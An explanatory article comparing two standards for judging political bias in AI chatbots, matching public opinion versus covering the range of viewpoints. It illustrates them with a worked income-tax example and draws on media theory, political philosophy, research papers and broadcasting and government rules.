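# Political bias in AI systems: matching public opinion or covering the range of viewpoints

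## Two meanings of political bias

Political bias in an AI system or a news outlet is a lean in its output toward one political side. Calling an output biased requires a standard for what unbiased output would look like, and critics of AI systems use at least two. Some complain that a chatbot's answers do not match public opinion, because it favours positions that most people reject or favours popular positions by a wider margin than the public does. Others complain that it leaves positions out, so that someone who asks about taxes or immigration never sees a view that many sensible people hold.

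Researchers have made both complaints. Shibani Santurkar, who led an early comparison of AI answers with opinion polls, argued for a closer match with public opinion in *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. *POW* (2025), a paper on the range of political positions that AI systems will express, argues that a system that cannot or will not discuss alternative viewpoints narrows democratic debate. Because "bias" covers both complaints, a company can truthfully announce that it has reduced bias after addressing only one of them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, acknowledged in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

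### How a chatbot acquires a slant

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Nobody writes their political answers by hand, so a slant can appear without anyone choosing it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples from the internet and elsewhere. The model predicts how a text continues, and when a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the numerical strengths of the model's internal connections. This produces a "base model", which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers may train it further on examples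 of good answers, or have people rate its outputs and train it to produce more of the kind they preferred. Developers can also use written principles. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the speaker as a conservative or a liberal. Companies can also add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each conversation.

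Politics can enter at either stage. The training text is not a representative sample of the public, since the amount of text that favours a tax cut depends on how much its supporters publish rather than on how many supporters there are. In post-training, as Stanford HAI noted, the opinions of the people who rate answers, and of the companies that hire them, can influence the model. This can happen without any political intent, because a rater who finds one line of argument better reasoned than another will reward it with a higher rating. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Position*, a paper on how AI systems could reflect diverse values, that training on human feedback usually aims at the average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise. If 60 percent of raters prefer one answer and 40 percent another, such training pushes the model toward the first answer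 and does nothing in particular to preserve the second.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters more. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, point to the political make-up of the training text. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes the leanings to post-training, at least on geopolitics, and tests this by giving the same questions to base models and their chat versions. The answer matters a good deal to anyone trying to repair a model, but it does not settle which complaint is right, because both concern the model's output, regardless of its cause.

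The question matters because many people use these systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). According to CTV News, the figure was 900 million in late February. Chatbots answer in private conversations, so a user cannot easily know what the same system told anyone else, whereas a newspaper's slant is public and rivals can point to it.

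### One question, five positions

Suppose a country is arguing about its top rate of income tax, and people hold one of five positions:

1. Cut it sharply (10 percent of people).
2. Cut it a little (20 percent).
3. Leave it alone (40 percent).
4. Raise it a little (20 percent).
5. Raise it sharply (10 percent).

Multiplying each number by its share and adding up gives the average position: 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.

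Four sources, which could be chatbots or newspapers, might cover these positions in different ways. Source A always gives position 3. Source B gives each reader one position, picked at random in proportion to public support, so 10 percent of readers get position 1, 20 percent get position 2, and so on. Source C presents all five positions to every reader and gives them equal space. Source D presents only positions 1 and 5, also with equal space.

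Total variation distance measures how far a source's output departs from public opinion. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each position's share of the output and its share of public opinion. The sum is halved because it counts each mismatch twice, once where a position is overrepresented and again where another is underrepresented. The result is the share of the output that would have to change to match public opinion exactly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of this research, lists total variation distance among the common measures.

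For Source A, the differences are 10, 20, 60, 20 and 10 points. They add up to 120, and half of that gives a mismatch of 60 percent. Source B has no differences over many readers. Source C gives every position 20 percent, which is 10 points too much for each extreme and 20 points too little for the middle. Those differences add up to 40, for a mismatch of 20 percent. Source D's differences are 40, 20, 40, 20 and 40 points, which add up to 160, for a mismatch of 80 percent.

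| Source | Average position | Mismatch in shares | Positions one reader sees | Positions all readers together see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always position 3 | 3 | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| B: one at random, by support | 3 (in expectation) | 0% (over many answers) | 1 | 5 |
| C: all five equally | 3 | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| D: only 1 and 5, equally | 3 | 80% | 2 | 2 |

All four sources have the same average position, so an auditor who checked only the average would pass Source D, which never mentions any of the positions that 80 percent of the country holds. Countries with very different opinions can also have the same average. If half the people wanted a sharp cut and half a sharp rise, the average would still be 3, but Source D would match the public exactly and Source A's mismatch would be 100 percent. For this reason, Sorensen and colleagues urge researchers to compare whole distributions of answers,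 meaning the share that each answer receives, rather than comparing averages, which has been the usual practice.

Representativeness is how closely the positions a source expresses match those held in a named group, called the reference population. In the weak sense, a source is representative if it matches the group's average position. A much more demanding sense requires it to match the distribution of positions. Source B is representative in both senses, and Source A only in the weak one.

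Readers would also have the most reason to resent Source B, because its perfect score applies only to its answers as a whole, which no reader sees. One person in ten hears only that the rate should come down sharply. No single answer from Source B is closer to the public than Source A's answer is. The mismatch is 60 percent for an answer at position 3, the same as for Source A, 80 percent for positions 2 and 4, and 90 percent for positions 1 and 5. Even after ten independent answers, there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) that a reader has never seen position 1.

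What Source C offers is range: the number of distinct, reasonably held positions that a source presents, whatever their popularity. Range can describe one answer or a whole body of answers, and the last two columns of the table show how much hangs on which. Source B has full range across its readership and almost none within an answer. (Researchers have formal names for the two targets, distributional pluralism for what Source B does and Overton pluralism for what Source C does.)

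A source can score well on matching and still omit a viewpoint. If Source B never gave position 5 and gave position 4 to 30 percent of readers, its mismatch would be only 10 percent, half that of Source C, but one person in ten would hold a view that the source never expresses. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point with a three-answer question and recommend checking separately for missing answers whenever an overall matching score is reported.

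The two standards are still compatible if the answer is long enough. A long answer could set out all five positions and give them 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of the space, for a mismatch of zero and a range of five. Even then, it would cover the small camps only briefly. In an answer of twenty sentences, the case for a sharp cut would get two. A short answer doesn't have room for all five positions in these proportions, and most of the conflict between matching and covering arises because readers ask for short answers.

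Source D meets a different standard, two-sided balance, which means treating two opposed camps, such as left and right, equally. It is fair to both the people who want a sharp cut and the people who want a sharp rise, but it omits the other three of the five positions and has the worst mismatch of the four sources. Two-sided balance has obvious appeal in a country with two large parties, and much of the public argument about AI is based on it. Anthropic published an evaluation in 2025 that uses this standard. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and checks whether both get the same depth and engagement. Anthropic also wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where people lack consensus, which is closer to covering the range of viewpoints, but a paired test cannot detect when a model omits a position that belongs to neither side.

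### What the example leaves out

The five positions sit on a line because a tax rate is a number. Someone who would abolish income tax and tax land instead has no place on that line, and neither does someone who cares less about the rate than about which level of government gets the money. Political outlooks as a whole don't fit neatly on one line either. A common alternative uses two axes, one for economic questions and one for social questions such as abortion or religion. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) scores language models from −10 to 10 on each of two such axes. A single left-right line would put a voter who is left-wing on economics and conservative on social questions somewhere in the middle, among people she disagrees with, while two axes give her a separate position. Even two axes are a simplification. Researchers at Brookings, an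 American think tank, gave chatbots political orientation tests and cautioned that such tests oversimplify beliefs that are specific to each issue and often highly nuanced.

This affects some measures more than others. An average position is meaningful only if the positions are ordered and evenly spaced. The mismatch in shares needs no order, but it therefore ignores distance, so a source that swaps position 1 for position 2 gets the same penalty as one that swaps it for position 5. Counting positions depends on where somebody drew the boundaries. If the supporters of a sharp rise are split into those who would spend the money on health care and those who would pay down debt, there are six positions instead of five. Source C, still giving equal space to each position, then increases that camp's share of its output from a fifth to a third, even though public opinion hasn't changed.

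Representativeness also requires choosing what to represent. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Henry Farrell recalls the French revolutionary Mirabeau's 1789 comparison of a representative body to a map drawn to scale. A mapmaker has to decide which territory to cover and which features to show. Farrell quotes a call for proposals in which OpenAI asked whether AI should by default reflect a median individual in the world, in the user's country or in the user's demographic group. These three individuals could have different views on tax.

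A match with a large population can also hide errors about the groups inside it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group prefer a given option. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences still gives the correct even split overall, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. The researchers behind the polling comparison that Stanford HAI described also cautioned that exactly matching public opinion could be a problematic goal. They offered their tool as a way to find discrepancies, without suggesting that developers should eliminate them.

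Covering the range of reasonable viewpoints requires someone to judge which ones are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A widely held factual belief can therefore count as reasonable even when the evidence contradicts it. Presenting such a belief as evenly matched with the well-supported answer is false balance, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

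They also suggest that a position could count as reasonable if it has a minimum level of support in a poll. In the tax example, a threshold of 5 percent keeps all five positions. At 15 percent, positions 1 and 5 drop out, so Source C includes two positions too many and Source D presents no reasonable ones. The range standard then depends on popularity, which it was supposed to ignore. Letting experts decide avoids this, but someone has to choose the experts. Economists, pollsters and a company's policy staff would probably draw up different lists of reasonable positions on the top rate of tax, so the same answer from Source C could be complete by one list and incomplete by another.

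## Arguments for each standard

### Reflection and openness in the news

Decades before ChatGPT appeared, news media researchers faced the same choice between matching public opinion and covering the range of views. In 1983 the media scholars Denis McQuail and Jan van Cuilenburg distinguished two meanings of diversity in media. Reflective diversity gives each view space in proportion to its support in society, while open diversity gives all views equal access. In the tax example, a newspaper with reflective diversity would give 40 percent of its space to people who want to leave the rate alone and 10 percent to people who want a sharp cut, while one with open diversity would give each group a fifth.

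McQuail later set out four frameworks, which Karppinen summarizes in *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*. Reflection is the proportional standard. Equality means equal access for every group and point of view regardless of popularity, so it corresponds to the older open diversity. Choice is the number of options available to a consumer among outlets and programmes. A country with five newspapers, each printing a different position, does well on choice even if most people read only one of them. Openness, in this later, narrower sense, means valuing new ideas and voices for their own sake. The person who would abolish income tax and tax land instead has most to gain from openness, because a newspaper could divide its space among the five familiar positions, either proportionally or equally, and never mention hers.

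These frameworks can conflict. A proportional standard gives views space according to their existing support, which depends partly on how much coverage they have already had. A newspaper that gives a little-known view little space helps to keep it little known. Karppinen reports that reflecting existing opinion more closely can therefore mean less equality and less openness, because it affirms the existing balance of forces. But if every idea has a claim to space, an editor has no grounds for refusing any, and McQuail warned that media can become more diverse without offering more of anything people value.

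*Responsieve diversiteit* (2020), a Dutch article, calls the proportional view of diversity obsolete and proposes "responsive diversity" instead. Journalists would aim for the widest possible mix of views in the news. They would also respond to the public's concerns by putting information into perspective, which includes confronting people with views they don't share. The second task might suit a chatbot better than a newspaper, since a chatbot answers one person at a time and can address the concern that person raises.

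### Why match public opinion

The democratic argument for matching public opinion starts from the equal standing of citizens. Nobody gets extra votes in an election for being eloquent or having time to publish, and a source that presents positions in proportion to how many people hold them applies the same principle to public information. Training text, by contrast, overrepresents people who publish a lot.

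Matching also limits the influence of the people who build the systems. A company must settle how its model will answer millions of unforeseen political questions, and Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that no designer could find the correct moral stance on all of them for every country and culture. Outsiders can use an opinion poll to check the designers' own idea of what is moderate. Two auditors who use the same poll and formula will get the same mismatch, but if each listed the reasonable views on immigration, their lists would probably differ. This advantage shrinks for questions that polls don't cover. Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people would give each answer.

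The choice of population is harder for some questions than for others. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which language models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to when asked in Armenian and in Azerbaijani. Stray thinks everyone should get the same answer, but a poll cannot supply one when the two populations disagree. A defender of matching can reply that for most domestic questions, such as income tax, the right population is obviously the people who will live under the law, but this does not settle whom to poll about a disputed border.

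Another objection is that public opinion may be uninformed, or may change next month. People can also hold more than one opinion at once. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, borrow an example of someone who would enjoy skiing at a new resort but who, as a citizen, opposes building it in a wilderness. Which of these opinions a poll records depends on its wording. One possible reply is to measure opinion after people have had time to learn and argue, as deliberative polls do with a random sample of citizens. The target then becomes what the public would think under conditions the organizers arranged, rather than what it thinks now.

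Matching may also entrench majority views. Dryzek and Niemeyer note that environmentalism and feminism reached the political agenda in the 1960s from outside the formal institutions of the state. A source that matched public opinion in 1955 would have given them hardly any coverage. Frequent polling would only partly solve this, because a view would still have to win supporters before it was covered.

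Matching public opinion gives bad results on factual questions. If one person in five believes something false about a vaccine, a model that matched the public would assert it in one answer out of five. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this standard can reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers before matching. That probably fixes the vaccine case, but limiting the model to reasonable answers is the central idea of the rival standard.

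The question behind these objections is why a mismatch with public opinion should count as a fault at all. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that any judgement of bias presupposes a normative baseline, a view about how things ought to be. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the polling comparisons, which show that models differ from the public but do not argue that the public's distribution of opinion is neutral. The argument from equal citizenship is an attempt to supply that missing justification. It is more persuasive for a system that makes decisions on people's behalf than for one that explains an issue to them, since people who ask for an explanation are not usually asking how many people hold each view.

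### Why cover the range

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for hearing unpopular views in *On Liberty* (1859). People who silence an opinion assume that they cannot be wrong, but people who felt certain have often been wrong. The silenced opinion may therefore be true, or may contain part of a truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear it defended will hold their own correct belief without knowing the grounds for it. These reasons don't depend on how many people hold the opinion, and Mill thought that mankind had no right to silence even a single dissenter.

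Stray and colleagues draw on Mill's argument that people should hear opposing views in their most persuasive form, from people who believe them. This argument applies well to someone who gets most of her political information from one chatbot and wouldn't otherwise hear the opposing case. Mill was mainly attacking suppression, though, and a chatbot that leaves out a view does not suppress it.

Deliberative theorists, who follow the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argue that a collective decision is legitimate if it comes out of a public debate that people can join on an equal footing and in which the better argument prevails, which can happen only if someone presents that argument.

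Dryzek and Niemeyer take this furthest, proposing that a democratic assembly could represent discourses as well as people. They define a discourse as a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions about who the actors are and what motivates them. On crime, one discourse stresses the psychology of criminals and favours retribution. Another treats crime as a rational choice and favours deterrence. A third blames social conditions and favours social policy. A fourth blames the offender's isolation from the community and favours restorative justice. A good debate on crime needs all four because each exposes weaknesses in the others, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how many people hold each one.

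Proportional representation could even do harm. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarization, which found that when most members of a group lean one way, discussion tends to push the group's average further in that direction. A panel that mirrors a lopsided public may therefore end up more extreme than the public. Including strong opposing voices from the start works against this. Dryzek and Niemeyer think debate may benefit even from a position nobody holds, and mention that the Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints.

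They also describe how to find the discourses. In one method, Q methodology, each participant ranks 35 to 60 statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then reduces the rankings to a few typical patterns, which are the discourses, and scores how closely each participant fits each one. The highest scorers for each discourse can speak for it in a panel of perhaps 15 to 20 people. In a study of Russia in the late 1990s, the two people who best fitted a discourse favouring economic development under a disciplined autocracy were a student and a construction worker who said he didn't care about politics. Someone filling quotas by age or occupation would have had no reason to pair them.

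One objection is that this gives power to unelected social scientists. Dryzek and Niemeyer answer that researchers should take the statements from ordinary political talk, involve citizens in interpreting the results, and ask the people chosen to represent a discourse whether its written summary describes them accurately. An AI developer could similarly ask people who hold a position whether a model's summary of it is accurate.

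The "agonistic" theory of the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe supports covering the range of viewpoints even if debate never finds the truth or reaches agreement. It assumes that political groups will always have incompatible values, so democracy needs opponents to treat one another as adversaries in a contest rather than as enemies to destroy. Stray infers that excluding people with repugnant views from normal politics risks a collapse into brute power struggles. On Stray's reading of Mouffe, the reason to include an unpopular view is that its supporters will remain part of society, rather than Mill's reason that the view might be right.

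### Where the range ends

These theories disagree about which viewpoints belong in the range. In *Threat or menace to media pluralism?*, Urkens, Harambam and d'Haenens (2025) study conspiracy-minded outlets such as the Dutch newspaper *De Andere Krant*. They propose judging an outlet by who gets to speak, how it presents its topics, and what it counts as knowledge, and they argue that the verdict depends on one's theory of democracy. Liberal theorists tend to count actors and their party affiliations, so they may see an extra outlet with new voices as a gain. Deliberative theorists care about reasoned argument. Agonistic theorists look at which perspectives a debate shuts out, so they find it harder to dismiss an outlet's challenge to accepted knowledge.

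Including a wide range of viewpoints risks false balance, a danger that Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) also raise in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each view. This works better for facts than for values, because evidence cannot show that liberty matters more than equality.

Stray suggests letting the context decide whether a chatbot presents a view. A chatbot need not raise the flat-earth theory whenever someone asks about the shape of the earth, but it should give the theory's best arguments to a user who believes it, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth will prove more convincing. It should also give the flat-earth arguments if an important policy depended on the question. This saves everyone else's time, but whether a view appears then depends on who is asking.

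Giving every view equal space also rewards tiny groups. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for *k* positions, any group of like-minded people that makes up at least one *k*th of the population is guaranteed a place. With room for five positions, the threshold is 20 percent, so the 10 percent of people who want a sharp tax cut have no guaranteed place of their own, but they would if there were room for ten. The rule reduces the editor's discretion, though somebody still has to choose *k*. It also includes positions based on how many people hold them, regardless of how good their arguments are, which Mill would not have accepted.

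### Definitions for AI systems

Sorensen and colleagues turned these ideas into definitions that a programmer could try to implement. Take a question *x* and all the possible answers *y*. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if it passes the looser test described earlier, either suggestive evidence or substantial public support. The Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time, becomes the set of all reasonable answers:

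W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

The definitions then describe three kinds of model:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model's response to *x* contains everything in W(x), as Source C's did in the tax example.
- **Distributional pluralism:** for a chosen population *G*, the model gives each answer *y* with the same probability as a member of *G* would. Source B did this.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the user names a perspective *a*, such as a political philosophy or a culture, and the model gives a response that follows faithfully from *a*. Asked to answer as a supporter of a sharp tax cut, it would make that case properly.

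Steerable pluralism is the most useful of the three to someone who wants help with a speech. It is less useful to someone who doesn't know which perspectives exist, because she has to name one to get it. Sorensen and colleagues add that developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and that a model representing a broadly defined group may reduce its members to a stereotype. They recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating a population, such as testing a survey before paying real respondents, and note that its randomness is a drawback where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Overton pluralism requires long answers. Sorensen and colleagues also concede that a single model may be unable to satisfy all the definitions, since Overton pluralism may conflict with distributional pluralism.

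The two standards are less independent than the formulas suggest, because popularity enters the definition of W(x) twice. A view can qualify as reasonable by having enough supporters, as the polling threshold in the tax example showed. A view with overwhelming support also counts as correct, so opposing views fall outside the window unless evidence supports them. In principle the evidence test protects unpopular views, but on questions of value, such as whether the rich owe more to the poor, it is hard to say what would count as suggestive evidence, so inclusion depends mostly on popularity.

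### Approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that true neutrality is impossible under any definition, because the political centre is itself a position, saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger, and even the wish to be neutral expresses particular values, such as tolerance. Neutrality is also technically difficult because a language model's answers can vary from one time to the next, so the model can be neutral on average and still give a biased answer, as Source B did. But Fisher and colleagues argue, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways of getting closer to it.

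| Technique | What it involves | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Frustrates users and may withhold information they need |
| Avoidance | The model says something related but not a direct answer | Can confuse, or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Long answers and false balance |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as biased | The biased content can still influence people |
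| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | No personalization |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Users must find and compare them |

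Reasonable pluralism is another name for the range standard, and neutrality through diversity is the old idea of a varied press. None of the eight approaches requires a model to match the distribution of public opinion. The closest is reflective neutrality, which matches the individual user's views, so each user would hear mostly agreement.

The best technique also depends on the question. Fisher and colleagues thought that questions about universal human rights needed a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an early model, gave several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a separate standard of neutrality for each type of request. Under these standards, a model should present balanced views when a user asks what the government should do, and correct any false premise in a question. If a user asks for the case for one side, the model should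 write it, and refusing counts as a failure of neutrality.

### Approval from opposing sides

Stray proposed a standard called maximum equal approval, under which the best answer to a controversial question is one that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. He prefers this to defining a neutral chatbot as one that never changes anybody's mind, because such a chatbot would have to hide good arguments.

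Stray and colleagues later made this precise. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval that two opposing groups give to an answer. They first discard any answer if another scores higher with one group and at least as high with the other. Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the first step, they could choose a refusal that both groups dislike equally, because its gap is zero.

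The researchers tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues with 7,434 participants, whose ratings of the answers they converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Answers that GPT-5.4 wrote for the conservative side averaged 0.74 among people on that side and 0.48 among people on the liberal side. Answers with one short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 and 0.69. This balanced format came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15 percent. People approved of balanced answers somewhat less than answers written for their own side, and the difference was largest among opponents of legal abortion. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because, in that person's view, the issue did not have two sides.

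Equal approval differs from covering the range. A coverage score never falls when an answer gains another viewpoint, but approval can, because people may dislike the addition or the extra length. Equal approval also accounts only for the sides that researchers list. If they divided the public in the tax example into people who want a cut and people who want a rise, an answer could please both groups and ignore the 40 percent who want no change. The definition extends to more than two sides, but Stray and colleagues would select them by how many people hold each position. Once selected, a group of 20 percent counts as much as a group of 60 percent.

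Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing order, much like the complaint about reflective diversity. Stray and colleagues reply that smaller groups already get more than their proportional share of influence, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other to a different source. They add that people often dispute which side is weaker. These are good reasons for starting from equality, and the researchers allow that unequal weights may sometimes be right. A harder problem is that approval does not guarantee truth. The researchers expect each side to punish the other's misleading arguments, but both sides could approve of a comfortable error they share. Their test covered only disputes about values, so it does not show how well the method would handle questions of fact.

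### Opinion or judgement

Part of this disagreement is an old one in political theory, about whether a representative should be a delegate, who does what the voters want, or a trustee, who does what he or she judges best for them. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. James Madison gave a reason to be cautious about trustees when he observed that enlightened statesmen would not always be at the helm.

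A model that matches public opinion resembles a delegate, who follows constituents' views, more than a trustee, who relies on their own judgement. A model that covers the range of viewpoints fits neither role neatly. It can set out the debate and leave the judgement to the user, although someone has already decided which views to include. The choice between the two roles becomes harder to avoid when a system recommends a vote or acts for someone.

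Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and asked several models to vote on their behalf. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off a "yes" or a "no" would leave the person. In one version, it scored each outcome from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The researchers multiplied each score by α^t, where *t* runs from 0 to 5 and α is between 0 and 1, then added the results. Suppose "yes" scores 30 in the first period and 70 in each later one, while "no" always scores 50. With α at 1, all periods count equally and "yes" wins by 380 to 300. With α at 0.2, the later periods count for little and "no" wins by about 62 to 47.

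When the trustees gave the long term more weight, support for restricting carbon emissions, on which experts largely agree, rose from 75 percent under the delegates to nearly 100 percent. But support for increasing immigration, on which the researchers saw no expert consensus, also rose, from 59 to 92 percent. The models already favoured more immigration when the researchers asked them without describing a voter. Across the contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its default position 63 percent of the time as a delegate and 83 percent as a trustee.

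Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees do better where experts agree and show more bias where they don't. Their results could also mean that the trustees were just following the model's own opinion. On every policy with an expert consensus, the models' default position was the same as the experts', so the trustees moved toward what the model already favoured whether or not experts agreed. To tell good judgement from a model's own opinion, researchers would need cases in which the model's default and the experts disagree, and this experiment had none.

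## What broadcasting rules, governments and AI companies require

Regulators, editors and AI companies have had to turn these ideas into instructions. Most ask for a range of views or for fairness between opposing sides, usually along with accuracy, and several combine these requirements without saying which takes priority. Hardly any ask for a match with public opinion.

### Broadcasting

From 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, enforced the Fairness Doctrine. Stations had to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and air contrasting viewpoints on them, but did not have to give those viewpoints equal time. In a 1974 report, the FCC told stations to look for the major viewpoints and shades of opinion in their community, so the doctrine was a standard for covering the range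 of viewpoints, although people often remember it as a rule about two sides. The FCC did limit that range, saying in the 1960s that it did not intend to make stations give airtime to communists.

The doctrine applied to a station's programming as a whole, so a station could broadcast the case for a new power plant on Monday and the reply on Thursday. A listener who missed Thursday's programme heard only one side. Source B in the tax example has the same weakness, and its readers are worse off than regular listeners, who would have heard at least some of the replies.

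The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), partly because radio frequencies were scarce, so the government could require the few licence holders to air views other than their own. Chatbots don't need a frequency, so that argument doesn't apply to them. In 1985 the FCC concluded that the doctrine was reducing coverage of controversial issues, because stations could avoid the duty to air opposing views by not covering an issue at all. It stopped enforcing the doctrine two years later. Similarly, an AI company that expects trouble over one-sided answers about abortion can train its model to decline the question.

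British broadcasters still have a duty of "due impartiality" under the Communications Act 2003, and the regulator Ofcom explains the duty in its Broadcasting Code. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, and it does not require equal time for every view. On major political controversies a broadcaster must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give them "due weight", either in each programme or in clearly linked ones. This too is a range standard, but Ofcom applies it to an amount of programming that one viewer might actually watch. Ofcom's rules come closer to representativeness at elections, when broadcasters must consider each party's past results and current support in deciding how much coverage to give it, so the electorate becomes the reference population.

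The BBC's thinking moved from two sides to many in *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*, a 2007 report for its governing body at the time, the BBC Trust. Broadcasters had traditionally pictured impartiality as a seesaw, with Labour at one end and the Conservatives at the other. The report proposed a wagon wheel, whose spokes point in many directions and need not come in opposite pairs. One of its principles was that a broadcaster can breach impartiality by omission, and that impartiality does not necessarily lie in the centre ground. By that test Source D fails because it is a seesaw, and Source A fails because it never leaves the centre. The report did not treat every spoke alike, though. On climate change it accepted that the evidence no longer justified equal space for opponents of the scientific consensus. (Researchers later studied BBC news to see how much had changed on air.)

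### Wikipedia's proportions

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy combines elements of both standards. Articles must cover the full range of significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. Editors must disregard how common a view is among the general public or among themselves. Views that only a tiny minority holds generally stay out of the main article.

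If half of the published argument about the top rate of tax favoured a small rise, a Wikipedia article would give that view the most space, even if only 20 percent of the country wanted it. The same rule gives little space to a popular false belief about a vaccine, because medical journals seldom endorse it. But any slant in the reliable sources passes into the article, and editors fight over which newspapers count as reliable instead of over the views themselves.

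In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) adapted Wikipedia's neutrality policy into eight criteria that AI models used to rate encyclopedia articles. They chose this policy partly because Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, doesn't define neutrality, although xAI presented it as the more neutral alternative. When they repeated 800 of the ratings without the definition, 86 percent were identical. The models seem to apply a similar standard of neutrality without being given one, perhaps because they learned it from Wikipedia.

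### European law

In cases from 2009 and 2012, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must ensure public access to impartial and accurate information, and to a range of opinion that reflects the country's political diversity. Gibbons (2015), in *Active Pluralism*, points out that this duty concerns only what is available. A country can meet it if every view is in print somewhere, even if nobody reads more than one. Gibbons calls this approach passive and wants media policy to encourage people with different views to engage with each other. A chatbot that will argue any position on request would satisfy the passive approach, even if some users never ask it to.

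That duty binds states. Newer European Union laws come closer to covering chatbots but do not specify how they should answer. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 gives people a right to a plurality of independent media content, but it covers media services, whose providers take editorial responsibility for what they publish. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to civic discourse and media pluralism, and that requirement can apply to a chatbot that operates inside one of them. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence how people vote, which is not the stated purpose of an ordinary chatbot. A company could comply with all three laws and still leave out any of the five positions on income tax.

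### The American procurement rules

The US government has gone further, though only for models that it buys. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
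- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily find them.

The first principle is an accuracy standard. The second is harder to classify because it specifies neither a population to match nor a set of views to cover. Its last sentence concerns what developers intend, so a model that leans left only because its training text does would not clearly violate it. Even a deliberate lean might be acceptable if the developer is open about it, and the order lets vendors show openness by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. This is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency.

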